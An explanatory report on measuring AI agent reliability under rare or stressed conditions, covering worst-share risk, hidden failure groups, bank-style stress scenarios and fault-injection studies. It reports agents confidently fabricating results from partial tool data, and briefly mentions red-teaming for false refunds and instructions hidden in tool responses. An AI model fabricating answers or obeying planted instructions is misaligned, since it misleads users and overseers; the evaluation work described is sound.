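The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. For *α* = 5%, setting *η* to 2% gives 38%, 10% gives 30%, and 60% gives 60%. The minimum is at *η* = 10%, the lowest risk in the tail. With this formula, we search for one number, *η*, instead of searching through infinitely many subpopulations.

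| Share of requests | Failure rate on the worst-served share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 2% or less | 60% |

A shop may find it easier to say what failure rate it can tolerate than to choose a share. Li and colleagues therefore define a *certificate*, *α**, as the smallest share for which the worst-share loss is still acceptable. If the shop tolerates 15%, the table puts the certificate between 10% and 20%. Bankrupt-carrier claims and gift returns fill the first 10% and contribute failures equal to 2% of all requests. Routine requests fill the rest:

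0.02 + 0.02 × (*α* − 0.10) = 0.15*α*

This gives an *α** of about 14%, so the agent fails at most 15% of the time on any group that makes up at least 14% of requests. A smaller certificate is better because it covers smaller groups. At the original refund shop, crises account for 4.8% of requests, or 13% if request volume triples during a crisis, so a certificate of 14% would give no assurance about them.

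If the shop wants to fix a share, it can use the size of the smallest regime it worries about. It can also combine several shares. If it gave equal weight to the overall average and the worst 5%, this agent would score 16.9%. Li and colleagues prove that a wide family of risk measures from finance amounts to taking the highest of a set of such weighted averages.

### Estimating a risk that nobody observes

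Averaging the worst 5% of individual results, without regard to attributes, is simpler but far too pessimistic. The agent failed on 3.8% of requests, so the worst 5% would include every failure and a few successes, giving a failure rate of 76%. An agent with no weak spot that failed on a random 3.8% of requests would also get 76%. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, who had used worst-share loss to train models, made the same objection in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), noting that a high observed loss may be only noise. Using conditional risk solves this, since the agent with random failures has a conditional risk of 3.8% everywhere.

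The shop sees whether a request failed but not how likely it was to fail. To estimate worst-share performance, Li and colleagues first use part of the data to train a machine-learning model of any kind to predict loss from the attributes. They then apply the model to the rest of the data, select the share *α* of cases with the highest predicted loss, and average those predictions. To correct this average, they add the mean of actual minus predicted loss among the selected cases.

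For example, suppose the shop sets aside 10,000 requests for the second stage. The worst 5% is then 500 requests, made up of 300 gift returns and 200 bankrupt-carrier claims. The model selects the right 500 and correctly predicts a 10% failure rate for the gift returns, but it predicts only 45% for the carrier claims, so its average prediction is 24%. If 30 of the gift returns and 120 of the carrier claims failed, the actual rate is 30%, and the correction adds the missing six percentage points.

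To avoid wasting data, Li and colleagues split the record into several parts, use each part in turn as the second-stage data, and average the results. They prove that the corrected estimate converges at the usual statistical rate, at which four times the data halves the error, even if the predictions improve somewhat more slowly.

The correction doesn't help if the model selects the wrong cases. If it had picked 500 gift returns, the corrected estimate would have been 10%. The worst 5% of requests have the highest average risk of any 5%, so poor predictions tend to make the agent look better than it is.

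Small shares also leave little data. With 10,000 requests, the standard error is about two points for the worst 5%, five points for the worst 1%, and 15 points for the worst 0.1%, which is only ten requests. Li and colleagues' guaranteed error bounds grow in proportion to 1/*α*. As a partial remedy, *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) suggests training a generative model on the test data and using it to produce more cases from small groups. In the paper's experiments, this often gave more accurate estimates than the few real cases alone, because the generator can apply patterns from the whole dataset to a small group. However, the generated cases add no new information, and a poor generator introduces errors.

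### Blood thinners and satellite images

Li and colleagues applied the measure to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose ideal dose can vary tenfold between patients. Earlier research had found that a simple linear model predicted doses as well on average as more complicated ones. Using records of 4,788 patients, with all their recorded characteristics as attributes, Li and colleagues checked whether this was also true for the worst-served patients. They considered shares down to 5%, the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The linear model performed as well as the others at every share, so there was no reason to prefer a more complicated one. But all the models did badly on small groups, with losses up to six times the average.

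In their other test, Li and colleagues used four image models, now dated, to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, such as types of building. Three were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fourth was based on CLIP, a 2021 model trained on 400 million images with captions. Li and colleagues calculated worst-share loss using only images taken up to 2013, then tested the models on images from 2016 to 2018.

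| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Loss, later images | Loss, later images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet (standard training) | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet (invariant training) | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 5.61 |

The models had similar accuracy on the earlier images. The DenseNet with invariant training, a method meant to make a model work equally well across settings, had the lowest average loss, but the CLIP-based model had the lowest loss on the worst share of cases, by a margin that grew as the share shrank. On the later images, it was the best on every measure, especially in Africa, where all four models did worst.

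This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only four models, and Li and colleagues included the CLIP-based one because others had already found it robust. Average loss was also a decent guide, since the model it favoured had the second-lowest loss on the later images, both overall and in Africa.

### When the record contains one crisis or none

Measuring worst-share performance only reweights cases already in the record. If the original refund agent's record covers only ordinary months, and the agent fails on 2% of every kind of request, its worst-share failure rate is 2% at every share. For a tolerance of 15%, its certificate is zero, the best possible value, even though the agent fails on 30% of requests in a crisis. The shop would have to estimate the unseen mass and test the agent under constructed conditions to learn anything about a regime missing from the record.

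A record with one crisis is better, but the theory assumes cases are independent. If the worst 500 requests all come from one carrier's collapse, the two-point standard error applies only to that collapse, and the error for the next crisis could be much larger.

Splitting the record at random also puts requests from the same crisis in both stages. The first-stage model can then learn the quirks of that crisis and seem to predict risk better than it would in a new one. Keeping each spell in a single part of the record prevents this. But if there has been only one crisis, the model that predicts its risks will have learned only from ordinary months.

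The bound can also be much too pessimistic about a particular regime. Suppose an agent fails on 60% of claims about antiques, which make up 5% of requests all year round. The worst 5% of requests are the antiques claims, so the bound on the failure rate in a crisis that makes up 5% of requests is 60%, even if the agent fails on only 30% of requests in that crisis. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too conservative when some subpopulations are more plausible than others.

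### Attributes that leave out the regime

The bound can be too optimistic if the attributes don't reflect the regime. Suppose 10% of a shop's requests are late-parcel claims. Four fifths of these arrive in ordinary months, when the agent fails on 5% of them, and one fifth in crises, when it fails on 55%. If the type of request is the only attribute, every late-parcel claim has a conditional risk of 15%. If the agent does better on everything else, the worst-share failure rate is 15% for any share up to 10%, even though the agent fails more than half the time on the 2% of requests that are late-parcel claims made in crises. Adding the day's share of late parcels as an attribute would separate these claims from the ordinary ones.

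Duchi and colleagues give the example of using the type of crime people committed to predict whether they will reoffend. Income and location may also affect reoffending and differ between racial groups, so a bound based on the type of crime alone could be wrong for some groups. They derive a wider bound that allows for unmeasured factors, but its width depends on how much those factors could change the risk. Adding attributes doesn't always help, because it makes risk harder to predict from a short record.

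Medical researchers call a related problem *hidden stratification*, meaning that a dataset contains unrecognised groups of cases on which a model may do much worse. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain, and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The model was therefore worse at finding untreated patients, who were in the most danger.

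The dataset had no label for chest drains. A radiologist noticed the pattern while reviewing the model's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also considered having experts list and label every important group in advance, but experts can leave out a group that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the information available to developers doesn't always match the failures that matter clinically.

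### How often automatic searches find the right group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether a computer could have found the drains. They clustered the X-rays using the network's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each image, and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed drains, and 84% of those in the low-error cluster did. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model was much better at spotting metal implants than joint degeneration, but the high-error and low-error clusters contained similar proportions of each.

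*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a possible reason for such failures. Training teaches a network to ignore details irrelevant to its task, so its embeddings may omit the detail that defines a badly served group. A shop that clustered its agent's summaries of requests would have the same problem if the summaries left out the carrier's name.

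Researchers usually test these searches by planting a group on which a model does badly and checking whether the search finds it. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues built 1,235 such tests for *Domino* (2022), using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Earlier methods found the planted group in at most 23% of them. Domino, which uses embeddings that represent images and text in the same way, found it in 36% and could also describe groups in words. The newer method in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) was more precise than Domino on a benchmark of planted groups. Even so, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is no group on which the model does badly.

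In real data, nobody knows the true groups. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Domino to a chest X-ray model and found groups with under 60% accuracy, while most groups were around 90%. Dividing patients by recorded facts such as age and sex revealed no group that bad. On images of skin lesions, the search found a group of 738 with 5% accuracy. All but 17 of them were harmless, so nearly the whole group must have been false alarms. Because the search used the model's predictions as well as the images, it may partly have just grouped false alarms together.

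Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (*CB-SLICE*, 2026) warn that some discovered groups of cases reflect noise. They also object to having a separate language model explain what a group has in common, because it can't see how the evaluated model made its decisions. Their own method works only on models that predict human-readable concepts before answering, which rules out most agents. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) instead asks a person whether selected cases belong to a group and uses the answers to refine the group.

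Worst-share performance can also be the starting point for finding groups that a model serves poorly. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) does this for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The model's AUC was 0.986 over about 61,000 hospital stays and 0.919 on the worst-served 5%. The researchers then looked for simple rules that described the worst-served 10%, using up to three of 91 patient characteristics. They found 13 groups, and the model performed worst on patients with anaemia and an unspecified lung disease, where its AUC was 0.81. An exhaustive search of 34,716 possible groups returned 748, including all 13. The shorter list is easier to act on, though several of its groups overlap heavily.

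### Language models and agents

Checking thousands of possible groups makes it likely that some will look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tests a safeguard against this for language models. The evaluator lists yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether the question is long, and compares error rates with and without each property. Shuffling the yes/no labels shows how large a difference chance can produce. A property whose difference is larger than that must then show a similar difference on held-out questions.

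One test of the method used 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of questions wrong when finding a project's code took three lookups, and 7.5% when it took one. The method confirmed this pattern and five others, four of them closely related to it. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

Those empty results are weak evidence that no difference exists, because in simulations with similar numbers of questions, the method confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A difference had to reach 36 to 47 points before the method had an 80% chance of confirming it. A standard correction for testing many properties found the same six patterns and gave fewer false reports in simulations without any real pattern. The set-aside questions helped both methods, so a shop could keep that check and use the standard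 correction.

For agents, failure categories usually come from transcripts of failed episodes. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, has a language model find the first clear mistake in each transcript. People then review clusters of these mistakes to choose categories, and a language model assigns each mistake to one. *ProbeLLM* (2026) clusters wrong answers from language models and describes each cluster in words.

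*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to agents. The researchers collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and supporting software, and produced 536 descriptions of what went wrong, such as planning an action without carrying it out. They then matched held-out failures to these descriptions, and a language-model judge agreed with 88.5% of the matches. Two people who checked a sample of 30 failures accepted 90% of the descriptions and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones.

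An accurate description of an agent's mistake in one transcript may do little to predict what the agent will do next. Huang and colleagues therefore built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed details such as the subject or file format. They began testing 119 explanations this way and had at least three new tasks for 94 of them. The same mistake never recurred for 48 of those 94, and it recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks for only 20. An evaluator who read only the original transcripts could have mistaken many one-off errors for lasting weaknesses.

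Transcripts of failures also can't show how often an agent fails under given conditions, because that requires counting its successes too. If an agent failed on 40 claims about late parcels, its failure rate would be 80% if the shop had received 50 such claims, but 2% if it had received 2,000. To connect the failures to a regime, the shop would also need to record conditions such as carrier delays and the number of requests waiting for every episode, including those where the agent succeeded.

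## Designing stress scenarios for conditions the record lacks

An evaluator can't tell from past scores how an agent would handle a regime it has never encountered, so they have to construct a set of adverse conditions, called a *stress scenario*, and run the agent in it. Bank supervisors have long designed such scenarios because they need to know whether banks would survive a severe recession, and recent data usually don't contain one.

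### How supervisors construct a crisis

In a *historical replay*, a bank calculates what it would lose today if the price changes of a past crisis, such as the one in 2008, happened again. Nobody can call the scenario impossible, and it shows which prices fall together. But it can't include risks that have emerged since then.

In a *hypothetical scenario*, supervisors invent a crisis and write out a path for each economic variable, such as unemployment or house prices. The crisis can be unlike any that has happened before, although recent experience tends to limit what people consider plausible.

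A *reverse stress test* starts from failure and works backwards. A bank might suppose it has run out of cash, then look for combinations of events that could have caused this. British regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests since 2010. The method can uncover a danger that nobody would have chosen as a scenario, but it doesn't show how likely that danger is.

### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

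Each year the Fed tests large US banks against a hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the latest scenario with the previous one:

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | rises 5.9 points to 10% | rises 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | falls 7.8% | falls 4.6% |
| House prices | fall 33% | fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | fall 30% | fall 39% |
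| Share prices | fall 50% | fall 58% |
| Three-month Treasury rate | falls 4.3 points to 0.1% | falls 3.6 points to 0.1% |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | falls 3.3 points to 1.0% | falls 1.8 points to 2.3% |

Unemployment peaks at 10% in both years, so the shock is larger when unemployment starts lower. The Fed does this deliberately so that the test doesn't become easier in good times.

The Fed then used its models to project each bank's results over nine quarters. In the projection, the 32 banks lost a total of $708 billion. Their combined ratio of highest-quality capital to assets, with riskier assets given more weight, fell from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering. Every bank stayed above the regulatory minimum of 4.5%.

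The combined figure hides large differences between banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), the ratio fell from 11.2% to 6.7% at First Citizens and from 22.6% to 14.4% at Deutsche Bank's US arm, while Charles Schwab's never dropped below its starting level. Loan losses ranged from 0.7% to 20.7%, mainly because the banks lend to different kinds of borrower. Running every bank, or every agent, through the same scenario can reveal a lot about how they differ.

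Changing the scenario makes results harder to compare over time. In the 2026 bank stress test, capital fell less than in other recent years, partly because interest rates fell less in the scenario and left banks with more interest income. An evaluator who rewrites the scenario for each version of an agent will similarly have trouble telling whether a higher score comes from a better agent or an easier test, so at least one scenario should stay fixed.

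### The interest rates that nobody tested

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Signature Bank and First Republic failed between March and May 2023. None had taken the Fed's stress test. SVB had grown so quickly that its first test was not due until 2024, and the test covers holding companies, which the other two banks did not have. Even if SVB had taken the test, the Fed's scenario would probably have missed its main weakness.

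SVB had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. A ten-year bond bought for $100 that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $107 if the market rate falls to 0.75%, but only about $80 if it rises to 4%. The Fed's stress scenario in early 2022 was a recession with short-term rates near zero. Within a year, the Fed had raised its rate above 4.5%. A harsher version of the same scenario wouldn't have revealed the risk, because a deeper recession with lower rates would have made SVB's bonds look even safer.

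The test also measures losses, whereas SVB collapsed when its depositors left. They withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, on 9 March 2023. In a reverse stress test, testers could have started from a withdrawal of that size and looked for what might cause it. One possible cause is that customers notice the bank has to sell bonds at a loss. Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, so this would have led the testers to a scenario of rising rates.

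European supervisors passed the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia in a stress test in July 2011, and governments had to rescue it three months later when it ran short of funding. There is some evidence that stress tests help. Large US banks came through the 2020 recession after the tests had made them hold more capital. But governments supported the economy so heavily that year that nobody can say how the banks would have done without help.

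In 2024, the Fed tested banks against a rise in interest rates in a separate exercise that had no effect on capital requirements. Rates still fall in its main scenario for 2026.

### Building a scenario for the refund agent

An evaluator can start by listing what the refund agent relies on: the payment service, the carrier's tracking data, the order database, the company that runs the language model, and the staff who review difficult cases. The list should include conditions so familiar that nobody thinks about them, as low interest rates were for SVB. For the shop, one such condition might be that staff reply within a day.

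Ten dependencies that either work or fail give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test. The evaluator should concentrate on failures that a single cause could produce together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly warns that closer links between financial markets make several weak points more likely to fail at once.

Suppose a cyberattack disables the payment service in December. The agent can't confirm refunds, customers write again to ask for their money, and the staff who review cases are busy dealing with the payment company. On an ordinary day, the shop gets 70 requests, the agent passes 10% of them to staff, and staff can review 24. During the five-day disruption, requests triple, the agent passes on 30%, and staff can review only 12 a day. The table shows what each shock would do alone and in combination.

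| Shocks | Cases passed to staff each day | Cases staff can review each day | Backlog after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 24 | 0 |
| Surge in claims | 21 | 24 | 0 |
| Payment outage | 21 | 24 | 0 |
| Slow review | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Surge and outage | 63 | 24 | 195 |
| Surge and slow review | 21 | 12 | 45 |
| Outage and slow review | 21 | 12 | 45 |
| All three | 63 | 12 | 255 |

None of the three shocks causes a backlog by itself, but together they leave 255 cases waiting. Even if everything returned to normal on the sixth day, staff would clear only 17 more cases a day than arrived, so they would need another 15 days to catch up. A test that ended when the payment service came back would miss three quarters of the disruption.

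The shop could base the severity on the worst that similar shops have recorded, or run a reverse test to find the smallest change that causes a failure. Suppose failure means a backlog that grows every day. With staff at full strength and the agent passing on its usual 10% of requests, requests would have to rise to about 3.4 times normal. During a payment outage, when the agent passes on 30%, a 15% rise is enough. The shop's managers can easily imagine an outage in a slightly busy week, though they might dismiss a tripling of requests as far-fetched.

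Severity also depends on episode length. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that injects faults with a probability of up to 50% at each step where a fault is possible. Even at 10%, a refund that takes ten such steps has a 65% chance of meeting at least one fault.

### Running and scoring it

The evaluator runs the scenario with a simulated payment service and simulated reviewers who take a set time to reply. All the requests have to share one queue, because separate tests would miss the kind of congestion that held up Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. The evaluator then reruns the same requests in ordinary conditions, without the extra claims that created the surge. Without this matched run, a lower success rate might only mean the requests were harder.

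Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Kraishan (2026) found in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. When a tool the agent needed was missing, 39.9% of runs matched the fault-free result, a clear drop. Kraishan could not distinguish the effects of timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values from ordinary variation. An evaluator who assumed that fault-free runs always agree would have blamed all four faults for changes that happen anyway.

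A success rate leaves out some of the worst mistakes. A payment service can send the money and then time out before confirming it, so an agent that simply tries again will pay the customer twice. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites evidence of such duplicates when agents blindly retry tools that change something. The shop should count double payments and false promises that a refund is on its way separately from honest statements that it will be late. It should also record how long the agent takes to pay all the delayed refunds once the service returns.

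Each run of the scenario counts as a single spell, so the evaluator should do many runs, varying the date, the length of the outage and the mix of claims. The runs still cover only crises the evaluator thought of, and they don't show how often a real one will occur.

### Experiments with broken tools

Researchers have published many tests of this kind since the start of 2026. Most intercept an agent's tool calls and change what comes back. The most consistent finding is that agents handle visible errors much better than plausible wrong answers. In Kraishan's 1,920 trials, which covered six models and 24 tasks, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an error and 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value.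 Telling the agents to check each result made no difference.

Agents can be more likely to fabricate an answer when they receive incomplete data than when they receive none. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault. The agents gave the correct result in 19% to 68% of runs and confidently stated a wrong or unsupported one in 6% to 26%. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the answer was $48,750. Agents fabricated an answer in 38% of runs with partial data, compared with 15% when the system denied them access. A shop should therefore test its agent with an order database that returns only some of a customer's orders, as well as one that returns nothing.

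Kaynar and colleagues also had a stronger model monitor the agents, with code to check their answers against the tools' output. This raised correct results from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

A fix for one fault may do nothing for another. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded agents using tools that worked correctly, then replayed each run with one tool response changed. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Having the weakest agent retry failed calls raised its success on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but no fix got it past about four in ten when the data were out of date. Retrying could also make a refund agent pay twice, so the shop would have to combine it with a check on whether the refund had already been paid.

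Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix of faults on bug reports for 1,774 tool repositories. They tested two models in each of three software frameworks, with and without faults, over 1,350 runs. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But between 88% and 97% of the runs with faults finished, so someone who counted only finished runs would have seen little wrong. The larger model held up no better than the smaller one, although the margin of error was wide.

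People file bug reports about faults that last, and 91% of the faults in this mix were permanent. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred came and went. The experiment is therefore much more informative about permanently broken tools than about temporary regimes, and it can't show whether an agent returns to normal after a regime ends.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined tool faults with rephrased requests in tasks that included customer support and online shopping. Agents that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that also reflected on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. That difference could easily be due to chance, and both models tested are now old.

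Fewer studies have looked at load. In *HiveMind* (2026), simulated agents shared a simulated connection to a language model that accepted a limited number of requests per minute. Five agents worked without trouble. With ten or more, 72% to 100% failed without a scheduler to coordinate their requests, compared with 0% to 18% when there was one. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from. Real agents might try again, which could help them survive or make the congestion worse.

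*AgentRM* (2026) measured delays when agents' turns ran in order of arrival. With three agents and 5% of turns hanging, 95% of turns finished within 70 seconds. With ten agents and 10% of turns hanging, 95% finished within 640 seconds. Because the number of agents and the share of hanging turns both increased, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the longer delay.

None of these experiments combines broken tools with a surge in work and slow human review. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) comes closest to testing a joint shock. Its agents played a game in which they had to find keys and an exit on a grid while their view was unreliable, hazards spread and the rules of movement changed. Four of the five models won between 22% and 50% of games, depending on the size of the grid, and the fifth almost never won.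 GPT-5.2 won more often than Gemini 3 Pro on the medium grid (40% to 28%) but less often on the large one (26% to 38%).

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka concluded that model rankings change with conditions, but they ran only 50 games per model on each grid. Each of those percentages therefore has a standard error of six or seven points, so the reversal in rankings may be due to chance. When they varied one difficulty at a time, they ran five games per setting, too few to establish whether the difficulties reduce performance more together than separately.

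### Replayed holidays and adaptive attackers

Joint shocks suit crises, but a test for a holiday peak can draw more on real data. The shop can replay last December's requests at the times they arrived, adding more if the business has grown. Only each customer's first message is safe to replay, because the later ones depended on what last year's agent replied. Simulated customers can supply the rest of the conversation.

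Fraudsters return to an agent that pays them, so a scenario cannot assign adversarial periods a fixed frequency. The shop could instead hire people to attack its agent, let them see its replies and change their approach, and record how many attempts they need to obtain a false refund. It should also measure how long its own staff take to notice and fix the weakness. These two measurements indicate how attractive the agent would be to fraudsters. Automated searches can supplement the work of people who have a reason to keep trying, but cannot replace it.

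A fixed set of attacks is useful only as a minimum check. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, all five agents resisted all ten attempts to manipulate them with instructions hidden in a tool's response. The researchers had prepared those attempts in advance, whereas a real attacker would have tried something else after the first refusal.

### Scenarios known in advance

If developers know the scenario, they can prepare for it without making the agent more reliable. The same worry is central to a dispute over the Fed's tests. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it set banks' capital requirements using models and scenarios that the public could not comment on. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to open its models and scenario design framework to comment, and it later froze the requirements until 2027 while it considered the responses. In a Federal Reserve (2026) statement, Vice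 Chair Michelle Bowman said public feedback would improve the test and increase confidence in it.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the proposals, arguing that banks would adjust their business to do well in the published models and that this would weaken the test. In 2013, Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, had warned that if banks copied the Fed's models to predict their results, the industry could end up with a "model monoculture" in which everyone had the same blind spots.

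Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't correct errors in a model they haven't seen, and a bank can't plan for a requirement it can't predict. The case for publishing the models and scoring rules seems stronger than the case for publishing next year's exact scenario.

Likewise, the shop could tell agent developers that the test includes payment outages and how it will score them, but draw new timing, severity and accompanying shocks for each test. A developer who prepares for payment outages in general has improved the agent. If the agent does much better in a published scenario than in a new one of the same kind, the developer has probably prepared for that particular test.

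Developers can also game the scoring. Suppose a developer knows that the test penalises false promises during an outage and adds a rule that sends every request to staff whenever a payment fails. The agent would never mislead a customer, but in the scenario above it would send staff 210 cases a day instead of 63, when they can review only 12. The shop would catch this only if it scored the backlog as well as the replies.

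### When agents act alike

Agents can make a crisis worse if many of them respond in the same way, which the scenarios so far don't test. Suppose a carrier fails, and refund agents at 100 shops can offer customers a replacement through a second carrier, which has room for 3,000 extra parcels a day. Each shop needs to send 100 parcels. An agent tested alone would get every parcel delivered. But if 60 of the shops used the same agent and it made the same offer everywhere, the second carrier would have 6,000 parcels to deliver and room for only 3,000.

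Financial regulators worry about a similar problem in markets. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told members of parliament that the Bank was using scenarios and simulations to study the risks from AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests would focus on "herding", in which many agents react to events in the same way. In November Barr warned that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he also expected agents to be able to move deposits as soon as they detected signs of strain, leaving banks less time to react.

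Both warnings are mainly about the future. Barr said traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a survey of British financial firms in which 46% had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thought the use of agents in critical financial functions was limited so far. It also noted that harm could arise even if every agent worked as intended.

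Testing for this requires many agents in one environment. The Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are doing so in Project Logos, which uses simulated markets with AI agents as portfolio managers. An evaluator could run 100 simulated shops and raise the number that use the same agent from one to 100, noting how many it takes before deliveries start to fail. The result describes the whole group of shops, so it can change when another shop buys the agent, even if the agent stays the same.

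Supervisors have a precedent in the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario. It examines how banks, funds and insurers would affect one another in a crisis, instead of testing each alone. Robinson reported in *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* that the first one led the Bank to warn of "a jump to illiquidity" in the sterling corporate bond market. A second, on private markets, is due to finish in 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next scenario, but that the Bank had not decided.

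### Testing banks against AI

Several of the Bank's other plans involve AI but do not test any bank's agents. Its 2027 test of operational resilience will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It aims to show how banks would respond to disruption such as a sophisticated cyberattack and restore their services. A separate exercise in December 2026 covers how the authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once.

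A bank could do well in both and still use an agent that makes bad loans in a recession or pays customers twice during an outage. A bank with a reliable agent could also do badly, because the agent doesn't protect the rest of the bank's systems from hackers. An attack can disable something an agent relies on, so a bank could use the same simulated outage to test both its staff's recovery plan and its agents.

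Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank could answer more convincingly if it had run its agents through a joint scenario and recorded how long its staff took to regain control.

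## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

A few hundred runs of a hand-built scenario are enough to measure a failure that happens one time in ten, but they provide almost no information about a failure that might happen once in 10,000 episodes, such as a mistaken refund of over $100,000.

If an agent fails with probability *p* and the evaluator runs *n* independent episodes, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative standard error, which is about 1/√(*np*) when *p* is small. Since *np* is the expected number of failures, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/*p* episodes. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, that is a million episodes. The refund shop, with 24,000 requests a year, would need more than 40 years to receive that many.

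*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that testing with far fewer episodes usually finds no failures. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a thousand episodes have a 90% chance of containing none. When no failures appear, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on *p*.

### Importance sampling

An evaluator can manage with fewer episodes by testing the agent mostly on dangerous cases and then correcting for having done so, which is called *importance sampling*. Each case *x* gets a weight

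*w*(*x*) = *d*(*x*) / *t*(*x*)

where *d*(*x*) is the probability of the case in deployment and *t*(*x*) is its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed episodes' weights, divided by the total number of episodes.

Suppose one request in 1,000 comes with a forged carrier document, and an agent makes a ruinous refund on 10% of those requests and on no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator builds a test in which half the requests have forgeries. To correct for this, each request with a forgery gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 2,000 test episodes, about 1,000 requests have forgeries and about 100 end in a ruinous refund. With 100 such refunds, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The estimate's relative standard error is just under 10%. Without oversampling forgeries, the evaluator would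 need about a million episodes to get the same precision.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that explains when this works:

(relative standard error)² = [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *χ*²/*r*] / *n*

Here *r* is the failure rate in the test, and *χ*² measures how much the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in deployment. In the example, *r* is 5% and the test makes every failure 500 times more common, so *χ*² is zero. The bracketed term is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and √(19/2,000) is 9.7%.

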